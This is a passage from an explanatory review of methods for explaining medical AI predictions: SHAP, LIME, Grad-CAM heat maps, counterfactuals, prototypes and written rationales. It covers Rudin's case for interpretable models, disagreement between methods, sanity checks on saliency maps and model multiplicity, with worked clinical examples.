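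Interventional SHAP is therefore the better choice for checking which inputs a model uses, but it runs the model on improbable patients. For example, it could combine one patient's very high creatinine with another's normal estimated kidney function, although laboratories calculate estimated kidney function from creatinine. The training data included no such patients, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Conditional SHAP avoids these combinations but requires estimating how all the inputs vary together, which is difficult when there are many. Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute in which one group of researchers recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose and another prefers the conditional version for risk management. The most common SHAP software uses the interventional version. If a display doesn't state which version it uses, a doctor can't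 tell whether an input with a positive share affected the prediction at all.

Conditional SHAP still doesn't identify causes. It would attribute the same half hour to obesity whether obesity caused sleep apnoea or a genetic predisposition caused both. Heskes and colleagues propose a version that distinguishes these cases, but the user must first supply the causal relationships between the inputs.

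### Why an attribution is not a cause

Lactate's 16 points come from comparing a known lactate with an unknown one, not a high lactate with a normal one. They therefore don't measure how much lowering the patient's lactate would cut their risk. With a normal value entered, the prediction might fall from 34% to 9%, a drop of 25 points, but the only way to find out how far it would fall is to run the model again.

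Even that would show only how the prediction changes. Lactate rises in sepsis largely because the illness disturbs the circulation and metabolism, so clearing it from the blood could lower the prediction without changing the infection, as could cancelling an antibiotic order. Yet Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have claimed in published studies that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. In other studies, researchers have claimed that an input with a larger attribution matters more to the underlying condition. No standard attribution method supports either claim without strong extra assumptions.

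An attribution can point in the wrong direction even when the model is perfect. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), patients eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, and 15% of them have the disease. A patient's reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some random variation. If two patients both have a reading of 125, the one who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate has about a 96% chance of having diabetes, and the one who ate 60 grams has about a 3% chance. The larger breakfast accounts for most of the rise above 85, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes.

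That is sound diagnostic reasoning, and Shapley values reflect it by giving high carbohydrate intake a negative share. But a doctor who read the share as a cause would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call an input like carbohydrate intake a suppressor, meaning that it has no connection with the disease on its own but improves the model's use of another input.

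Martin and Haufe's alternative calculation gives breakfast no importance. It treats glucose as though someone had set it by hand, so a reading of 125 would no longer be evidence of diabetes and breakfast would not help explain it. Their method needs a diagram of what causes what. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such a diagram from the data. In their lung cancer example, a genetic variant acts partly through smoking and body mass index, while ordinary SHAP treats all three as separate, direct influences. But Martin and Haufe point out that observations alone generally cannot establish what causes what, so a diagram estimated this way would still need checking against medical knowledge.

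True causes can also look unimportant. In hospital data simulated by Carriero and colleagues, smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. Smoking still ranked last among the inputs, because the model already used blood pressure and smoking added almost nothing to the prediction. A doctor who saw this ranking would be wrong to tell a patient that smoking does not affect the kidneys.

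### From one patient to another

Doctors may also use one patient's attribution to predict how the model would behave for another patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a 43-year-old's heart disease prediction. The doctor might assume that age has a similar value for similar patients of about this age. In one model this was roughly true, with most values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another, age had a positive value for some of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and a negative value for others, even when they were almost the same age.

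A plot of many patients' SHAP values against age would show this instability. But if the values rise with age, the doctor may also assume that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older (extrapolation) and that the model's predictions generally rise with age (monotonicity). Günther and colleagues found a case in which the SHAP values for age appeared to rise, but the patient's own prediction would have fallen as age increased.

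A small invented model shows how this can happen. It gives patients without angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) a risk of 10% if they are younger and 30% if they are older. With angina, the risks are 60% and 50%. One patient in ten has angina, half are older, and the two characteristics are independent, so the average prediction is 23.5%. For patients with angina, SHAP gives:

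| Patient with angina | Share for age | Share for angina | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | −1.75 | +38.25 | 60% |
| Older | +1.75 | +24.75 | 50% |

The share for age rises by 3.5 points from the younger patient to the older one, but the prediction falls by 10. The two move in opposite directions because the share for age partly reflects its effect in the other 90% of patients, in whom risk does rise with age. The share for angina also changes, which a plot of age alone would not show. Software can detect the problem by varying one patient's age, holding everything else fixed, and plotting the actual predictions. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers supply this check with the SHAP values.

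### Additive models, whose curves are the model

These inferences from one patient to another are valid if the model is additive, like the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues:

prediction = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is the curve for one input. Günther and colleagues explain that in an additive model, an input's SHAP value is the height of its curve, measured from the average. Everyone of the same age therefore gets the same contribution from age, and the age curve shows exactly how the output would change if only age changed.

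The sum is often in log-odds, which the model then converts into a probability. A contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which would raise a risk of 10% to 18% but a risk of 50% to 67%. The same height on the curve can therefore mean a larger change in risk for one patient than for another. Additivity also means that the model cannot give high lactate more weight in older patients unless its developers add a term for age and lactate together. Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect complex models to be additive overall, though some may be nearly additive among patients similar to a given one.

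Readers can mistake a model's associations for causes even when they can see its whole calculation. In the breakfast example, the ideal model is additive in log-odds. Each unit of glucose adds 0.4 and each gram of carbohydrate subtracts 0.16. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that carbohydrate prevents diabetes. Carriero and colleagues make the same point about ordinary regression, where researchers use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient as a causal effect.

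### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a prediction that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME gets these results in five steps:

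1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with a random selection of inputs switched off.
2. It runs the original model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the patient.
4. It fits a linear model to the predictions, using only a few inputs and giving priority to the copies with large weights.
5. It displays the coefficients of this linear model.

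In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with w(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the patient and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. A separate limit or penalty keeps the number of inputs small.

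The coefficients approximate how the model behaves near this patient, but the software determines what counts as near. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk whenever lactate is above 4 and 5% otherwise, and the patient's lactate is 6. If nearly all the weight falls on copies with lactate above 4, LIME gives lactate a coefficient of about zero. A wider neighbourhood would make the coefficient clearly positive. The doctor could not tell from either coefficient that the model has a threshold at 4.

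Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even for cases similar to the patient's, there may be no linear explanation that is faithful to it. LIME can measure how closely its linear model matches the original model's predictions for the altered copies of the patient's data, and a display could include this figure. LIME generates the copies randomly, so a second run can give somewhat different coefficients.

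KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME but weights the copies differently. With four inputs, for example, a copy that keeps one or three counts twice as much as a copy that keeps two. These weights produce Shapley values, which add up to the prediction. LIME's coefficients may not add up to it, and the two methods can rank the same patient's inputs differently.

LIME can still help developers find inputs that should not influence a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which patients' identification numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. LIME would list the identification number as a reason for the prediction, and a developer could recognise the error without assuming anything about causes.

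### Heat maps

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced one of the best-known ways to make a heat map. It works on convolutional neural networks, which analyse an image by passing small filters over it in a series of layers. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Each has high values where the image contains some pattern that the network learned in training. Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly each feature map influences the score for a diagnosis, and then combines the maps:

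αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the network's score for a finding such as pneumonia, and Aₖ is the value of feature map k in a given cell. The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ is the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

With two feature maps and four cells, the calculation might look like this:

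| Cell | Map 1 (α = 2) | Map 2 (α = −1) | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper right cell counted against pneumonia, but in the heat map it looks the same as the lower right cell, which had no influence. A radiologist therefore can't tell whether an uncoloured area counted against pneumonia or had no effect on the score. The map is also less precise than it looks, because the smooth outline of a coloured patch comes from enlarging a coarse grid. In a seven-by-seven grid, each cell covers about 2% of the image. Sarpong and Commey explain that averaging the derivatives can also produce a map that doesn't match what determined the score, which is why a later method called HiResCAM omits that step.

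A more basic limitation is that a heat map shows which area of an image influenced a prediction, but not which feature in that area the model responded to. *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a chest X-ray for which a model predicted pneumonia with 85% probability, with a heat map marking the area that contributed most. The model could have responded to the edge of a rib or the texture of the image, but a radiologist who sees an abnormality in that area may assume that the model detected it too.

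Cinà and colleagues also show an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of a model classifying a photograph of a dog. The heat map for "Siberian husky" marks the animal's snout and paw, which seems sensible, but the one for "transverse flute", made from the same photograph, looks almost identical. So colour in the expected place is weak evidence that the network used the expected feature. Colour in an implausible place is a better reason for suspicion, although some methods highlight conspicuous objects that the model does not use, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

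### Inputs with a clear clinical meaning

Cinà and colleagues argue that this problem is much less serious for tables of patient data. In an image, a single pixel has no meaning of its own, so a reader has to recognise a pattern across many pixels, such as a kidney or an area of fluid, and the network may have grouped those pixels differently. But a systolic blood pressure of 180 means the same thing to any trained user, whatever the other inputs are. If an attribution gives it 4 points, the user knows which measurement they refer to.

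Cinà and colleagues use the term "semantic match" for agreement between what an explanation refers to and what a person takes it to mean. Their example is Pacmed Critical, a device that the Amsterdam University Medical Center uses to predict adverse outcomes after patients leave intensive care. Cinà is affiliated with its maker, Pacmed. The device lists the inputs that contributed most to a patient's predicted risk and whether each raised or lowered it. A doctor who knows that a drug is responsible for the patient's blood pressure can then judge that the predicted risk is too high.

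For images, Cinà and colleagues outline a test. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a certain kind of heat map means "the network found fluid in the lung". Researchers would check that other images with similar heat maps all show fluid, and that other images showing fluid produce similar heat maps. If either check fails, the radiologist's interpretation is unreliable. The test is only a sketch and doesn't specify how similar two heat maps must be.

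The argument gives a good reason to trust attributions more for tables than for images, but it covers only whether a reader can tell what an input is. Cinà and colleagues say explicitly that it does not establish whether the amount of importance is sensible. A doctor can also recognize an input's name without realizing what it represents in the model. In the first Epic model, an antibiotic order partly represented a colleague's suspicion of sepsis, and in the kidney disease simulation, insulin stood in for diabetes.

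### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a record close to the patient's own for which the model gives a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand, contest or change automated decisions. Software searches for the record x′ closest to the patient's record x that falls on the other side of the decision threshold. For a sepsis alert, the result might be: "There would have been no alert if lactate had been 2.6 instead of 3.4."

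The smallest change that would cancel an alert depends on how developers compare changes in different measurements. They have to decide whether a fall of 0.8 in lactate is a bigger change than a fall of 15 beats a minute in heart rate. With another scale, the counterfactual for the same alert could involve heart rate instead of lactate, so the change shown is not necessarily the main reason for the alert.

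A counterfactual describes the output for only one altered record. Günther and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that a bank would have approved her loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She will probably assume that $20,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still apply in two years, when she has saved the money and is older. With a complex model, both assumptions can be wrong. In a hospital, other inputs will often change sooner. By the time a patient's lactate has fallen to 2.6, their heart rate and blood pressure will probably be different too, so the alert may remain.

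Günther and colleagues proved that a user can't learn anything reliable about a model's general behaviour from a counterfactual that fails under small changes to both the original record and the altered one. The user can't tell from the counterfactual alone whether it would fail in this way.

Counterfactuals are particularly easy to read as medical advice because they describe a change and its result. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen result had a lower predicted risk. A counterfactual for some patients could be that their predicted risk would have been lower if nobody had ordered the test. This would describe the model correctly, but a doctor could not use it to help the patient.

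### Similar cases and prototypes

Other methods show the doctor past patients whom the model treats as similar. A neural network converts each record or image into a list of numbers before making its prediction. The software finds the few past patients whose lists are closest to the new patient's and displays them with their diagnoses or outcomes. Prototype models make this kind of comparison part of the prediction. During training they select or learn a set of typical examples, often small image patches, and then score a new image by how closely it resembles each one.

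Doctors are used to reasoning from earlier cases, and a display of whole cases can include facts that an attribution leaves out. If the pneumonia model had shown similar asthmatic patients who survived, along with the care they received, a doctor could have noticed that they had all been in intensive care. Showing only their outcomes would have repeated, more vividly, the model's error of treating asthma as a sign of lower risk.

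The model's measure of similarity, however, may reflect something other than the disease. Two X-rays can have similar lists of numbers because they came from the same machine. When a prototype pairs a patch of lung with a patch from an earlier image, the clinician still can't tell, as with a heat map, whether the match is in brightness, texture or shape. The outcomes of a few similar cases also don't provide a risk estimate. If four of the five patients shown had sepsis, the new patient's risk is not necessarily 80%, because five cases are too few and the software did not choose them at random.

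### Written rationales

Written rationales look most like a colleague's explanation, but they can have the weakest connection to how the prediction was calculated. A large language model generates text by repeatedly selecting a likely next word or part of a word. If a doctor asks why a patient is at high risk of sepsis, the model may mention high lactate and low blood pressure because medical texts often give these reasons. This process does not guarantee that the prediction was based on those findings, even if the same language model made the prediction.

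In other systems, the language model receives a separate model's prediction and SHAP values and puts them into words. A reader who can also see the values can check the text against them. But the language model may still rewrite "lactate: +16" as "high lactate is causing this patient's risk", a causal claim that the SHAP calculation does not support.

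## Explanation methods for any model versus methods tied to one model

When a hospital replaces one sepsis model with another, it may want to keep the type of explanation its doctors already know. Model-agnostic (or transferable) methods allow this, but model-specific methods may not work on the new model.

| Method | Kind | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Transferable | Predictions for altered copies of the patient's record |
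| KernelSHAP | Transferable | Predictions with some of the patient's values replaced |
| Counterfactual search | Transferable | Predictions for records similar to the patient's |
| TreeSHAP | Model-specific | The branches of decision trees |
| Grad-CAM | Model-specific | The feature maps and derivatives of a convolutional network |
| Terms of an interpretable model | Model-specific | The model's own points, weights or curves |

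The two types of method calculate explanations differently, but a doctor may not see the difference on the screen. For example, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP can produce the same bar chart.

People who call a method transferable may be claiming any of three things:

- The software runs on any model.
- One display can serve clinicians whichever model made the prediction.
- An explanation found for one model also holds for another model, or at another hospital.

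Model-agnostic explanation software runs on any model by definition, but its explanations are not always comparable between models and do not carry over to a new one. SHAP bars of the same length can mean different things if one model's values are in percentage points and another's are in log-odds, or if the average patient differs between two wards. When a hospital changes its model, LIME has to be run again because the old explanations describe the old model.

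### The case for each kind

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that developers should be free to choose the most accurate model and explain it separately. A hospital that adopts an interpretable model also adopts that model's form of explanation, so staff may need retraining when a better model replaces it. An explanation method that works with any model keeps the format the same when the model changes, and it lets developers compare two very different models side by side.

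Separating the explanation from the model also makes it possible to give different people different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently went through 29,050. The explanation can also use inputs that differ from the model's. Many language models turn words into long lists of numbers that nobody can read, but LIME can still explain their predictions in terms of the words themselves.

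Their own example also shows a weakness. They used LIME to explain why two models, a logistic regression based on single words and a neural network, classed the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. Both explanations had the same format, so a reader could compare them easily. For the network, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination made the sentence positive. A clinician reading a similar chart for two interacting symptoms could conclude that each raised the risk on its own.

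Model-specific methods have advantages in speed and fidelity. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass through a network, whereas LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input. TreeSHAP also avoids the variation between runs that *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists as a general drawback of methods that work with any model. An interpretable model needs no separate calculation to explain it, which could go wrong, because the terms shown are the ones that produced the prediction.

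The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that interpretable models may be preferable when an exact explanation is legally or ethically required, or when a few carefully chosen inputs give the same accuracy as a black box. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often these cases arise.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful measurements in a table, simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones once someone has prepared the data properly. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her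 team gained more by using the results to find and fix errors in the data, which is easier with a readable model.

Her best-known claim is that "Explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black-box model for every patient, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches for only 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

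An explanation can match every prediction a model makes and still rely on different features. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in her data. An explanation could therefore reproduce many of the model's predictions with a rule about race. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the model used race.

This argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves simplified copies of the model, such as LIME's. An exact SHAP value is not a copy, and although it may hide an interaction, as in the earlier example of age and lactate, that makes it incomplete rather than false. Rudin herself suggests calling many of these displays "summaries of predictions", which would make doctors less likely to mistake them for the model's reasoning.

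A doctor often knows something that is not in the database and has to decide how far it should change the predicted risk. Rudin also argues that readable models make this easier, because with a points score the doctor can see whether the score has already counted that fact. Simple models are also easier to fill in correctly. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, has more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% for a score with five inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

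Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger rule to require organisations to prove that no similarly accurate interpretable model exists, and predicts that this would rule out black boxes for nearly all such decisions. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, and that companies would find it harder to profit from a model that anyone could copy.

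### Replies about images and misreading

The main objection concerns images. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, say that interpretable models such as decision trees often lack the capacity that images require. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, agree with Rudin about tables with relatively few patient records, but expect interpretable models to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy.

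*Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* (Cheong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to each side. The researchers trained a neural network to identify types of white blood cell in 23,227 microscope images. Separate software outlined each cell's nucleus and cytoplasm and measured features that haematologists use, such as shape and colour. The researchers then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to reproduce the network's answers from these measurements, and used SHAP to explain the forest. Where the forest and the network disagreed, the display showed "other reasons" instead of an explanation.

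Averaged over cell types, the forest reproduced the network's answers with a precision (positive predictive value) of 99.0% and a recall (sensitivity) of 98.5%. This close agreement doesn't prove that the network used the same measurements as the forest. Cheong and colleagues found that heat maps of the network matched the forest's most important features, which is helpful but indirect evidence.

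They also trained the forest on the experts' labels directly. Its precision was 99.2% and its recall 98.9%, compared with 100% and 99.7% for the network. Replacing the image with named measurements lowered both by about one percentage point, so Rudin could fairly ask whether the network is worth having. But a random forest is also too large to read, and another neural network had to outline the cells before they could be measured. Haematologists also have an established list of features for telling white blood cells apart, and pneumonia on a chest X-ray is harder to reduce to such a list.

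Another objection is that clinicians can misread interpretable models too. Babic and colleagues note that even a regression takes some background knowledge to understand and can be misread, as in the earlier example of breakfast and diabetes. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to notice and correct a model's mistakes. An interpretable model removes any mismatch between what is displayed and what the model calculates, but readers can still go wrong in other ways.

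### Disagreement between methods on tables of data

Explanation methods measure different things, so a hospital can't check one against another. They can disagree even about a model that anyone can read. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for each unit of lactate and 0.1 points for each heartbeat per minute. A patient has a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 110, and the averages are 1 and 80.

| Method | Lactate | Heart rate | Ranked first |
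|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the effect of one more unit) | 2 | 0.1 | Lactate |
| Gradient × input (that effect times the patient's value) | 6 | 11 | Heart rate |
| SHAP (that effect times the distance from the average) | 4 | 3 | Lactate |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor could not tell from a bar chart headed "most important factors" which of these it showed.

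Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often seen such disagreement. The data scientists cared most about which inputs appeared at the top of the list, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these concerns into measures of agreement. Suppose one method's top five inputs are, in order, lactate, heart rate, age, temperature and white cell count, and another's are lactate, age, heart rate, creatinine and breathing rate. The lists share three of five inputs, so feature agreement is 0.6. Only lactate has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.2.

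They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. Two of their datasets were tabular, with COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants in one and 1,000 loan applications in the other. Rank correlation is 1 when two methods rank all the inputs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger in the loan data, which has 20 inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. The plain gradient and gradient × input consistently disagreed, as they do in the table above.

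Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. None of the datasets was medical, so the amount of disagreement could differ in clinical models. There is little reason to expect less disagreement, though, because many clinical models have more inputs than the models in the study, and more correlation between them.

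Sarpong and Commey say that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each method defines importance differently. They cite a mathematical proof that no attribution method can satisfy every item on a short list of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that different methods agree more often. A doctor would then see fewer conflicts, but two methods that agree can both mislead, as they might about insulin in the kidney disease simulation.

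For tabular data, these results support Rudin's advice to try an interpretable model first. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that models with very few terms perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. In the pneumonia project, the additive model of Caruana and colleagues also discriminated about as well as the earlier neural networks, although they were not evaluated in the same test. If a complex model made of decision trees is clearly more accurate, TreeSHAP is a better choice than KernelSHAP because it avoids sampling error, but the display still has to show which method and reference patient were used.

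### Sanity checks on heat maps

Images have no list of named inputs to compare, and a heat map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heat maps should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. If its heat maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing how image content relates to the correct label.

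Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces a score back through the layers and keeps only positive influences, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from the two failing methods barely changed when all the weights were random. Both methods are model-specific, so access to a network's internal workings doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

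Other methods gave results that would be hard to judge by eye. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had random weights. The signs of the pixels' scores had changed, so pixels that had counted towards "bird" might now count against it, but a viewer would still see a bird. Adebayo and colleagues also noticed the resemblance to edge detection that Clark and colleagues later reported.

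They used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the random-weight test on chest X-rays with eight methods. A method passed if randomising the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray. Five methods failed for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed again, and this time Guided Backpropagation did too. The two studies used different images and criteria for passing, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights. A single pass or failure is therefore not enough to judge a method. Even a clear pass shows only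 that the map depends on what the network learned, and the map could still misrepresent it.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Arun and colleagues tested whether heat maps mark the disease by comparing them with outlines of pneumothorax and boxes drawn around pneumonia. Their score reaches its maximum of 1 when a map colours all of the marked area and nothing outside it. For comparison, they trained networks specifically to locate each disease and tested a fixed map showing the disease's average location in earlier patients.

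| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heat map (a method called XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average location in earlier patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heat map | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The fixed map uses nothing from the patient's own X-ray, yet it located pneumonia better than every heat map except XRAI's. XRAI located disease best of all the methods, but it failed the random-weight test for both diseases, so it was relatively insensitive to what the network had learned. For two other methods, maps from a network with random weights located pneumonia better than maps from the trained network.

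*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others outlined them independently. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the three radiologists' overlap. Its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. Its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but higher than theirs for two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

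The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heat map lay on the device in only 36% of cases. A radiologist who judged the prediction by the map would often have rejected a correct answer.

These benchmarks measure agreement with radiologists, not fidelity to the network. If a network detects pneumothorax by recognising the chest tube that treats it, a faithful heat map will mark the tube and get a poor score. The 2022 study acknowledges that its results can't show whether the method or the network is responsible for a badly placed map. Either way, a radiologist can't safely use the map to find the disease. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, clinical practices already use heat maps as a quality check on software that reads chest X-rays.

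Three-dimensional scans have produced even worse results. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 marked the slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The researchers' own model is a transformer that weighs each slice, and they consider its maps more informative.

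Newer image models can also have explanation built into their design, as Rudin recommends. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network whose structure produces a map of the image patches it used. The maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so the model passed the test that several post hoc methods had failed. This is encouraging, but the maps share the basic limitation of other heat maps.

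The tests on images therefore give little support to the main claims made for either kind of method, since methods tied to the network can be unfaithful to it and transferable methods have no clear advantage. Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both worked with large, ready-made regions of the image. Two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001. Because LIME and KernelSHAP use similar calculations, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained for that task. Such a network can help a radiologist find the abnormality, but it doesn't explain why a separate classifier made its prediction.

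### Whether an explanation holds for another model

Developers can often build many models that predict about equally well. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as

R(ε) = all models f for which error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

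where f₀ is a reference model that works well enough and ε is the extra error the developer will accept. If the reference model is wrong for 10% of patients and ε is 1%, the set contains every model of the chosen type that is wrong for at most 11%.

Two models in the set may be wrong about different people. If each is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients and the errors don't overlap, they will classify 200 patients differently. Two models can also make the same predictions from different inputs. Suppose creatinine and urea, two blood measures of kidney function, rise and fall together. One model might use only creatinine and the other only urea. An accurate attribution would give urea a share of zero for the first model and a large share for the second. The zero share means only that the first model doesn't use urea, so a doctor can't conclude from it that urea is unimportant in kidney failure.

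*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, reports that equally accurate models often give conflicting attributions, and that counterfactuals from one model often fail on another. For example, if a hospital retrains its sepsis model, an alert that would have cleared at a lactate of 2.6 might now clear only at 2.1. The explanation software would run just as well on the new model, but the old counterfactual would be wrong.

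Supporters of interpretable models see an advantage in having many accurate models for the same outcome, because a large set is likely to include a simple one. But this variety also limits what a reader can learn from the simple model, because its terms describe only one of many ways to predict the outcome. Someone who reads the whole model correctly could still be surprised by the next version, which may predict the outcome in a different way.

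Heat maps also vary between models. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on the pneumothorax images and compared the resulting maps on a scale where 1 means identical. XRAI was the most consistent method, at 0.64, and the least consistent scored 0.18. Two networks trained to locate the disease reached 0.98. XRAI's score fell to 0.49 between two different types of classifier. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, since two networks can reach similar answers from different parts of an image. Even so, a radiologist can't assume that a familiar colour pattern will mean the same thing after a model is updated.

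Moving a model to another hospital can have a similar effect. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. On the researchers' own images of glaucoma, most heat maps emphasised the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria suggest. On images from other sources this agreement disappeared, even where accuracy dropped only slightly. A hospital would therefore need to check explanations on its own images, even if it had already checked them on the developer's.

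### Validation in place of required explanations

Some researchers conclude that regulators should stop asking for explanations and concentrate on whether a model works. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation instead. They accept that explanations can help examine a model's general behaviour, but they think the user usually can't tell whether an explanation for a single patient is sensible and relies on intuition instead.

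Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", in which they feel better informed about the model but have learned little about how it works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to turn explanations into stories that fit what they already believe. Explanations may also make errors harder to investigate, because the investigator has to examine both the model and an imperfect account of it. If regulators approved only models that are easy to explain, patients might lose the benefit of more accurate ones.

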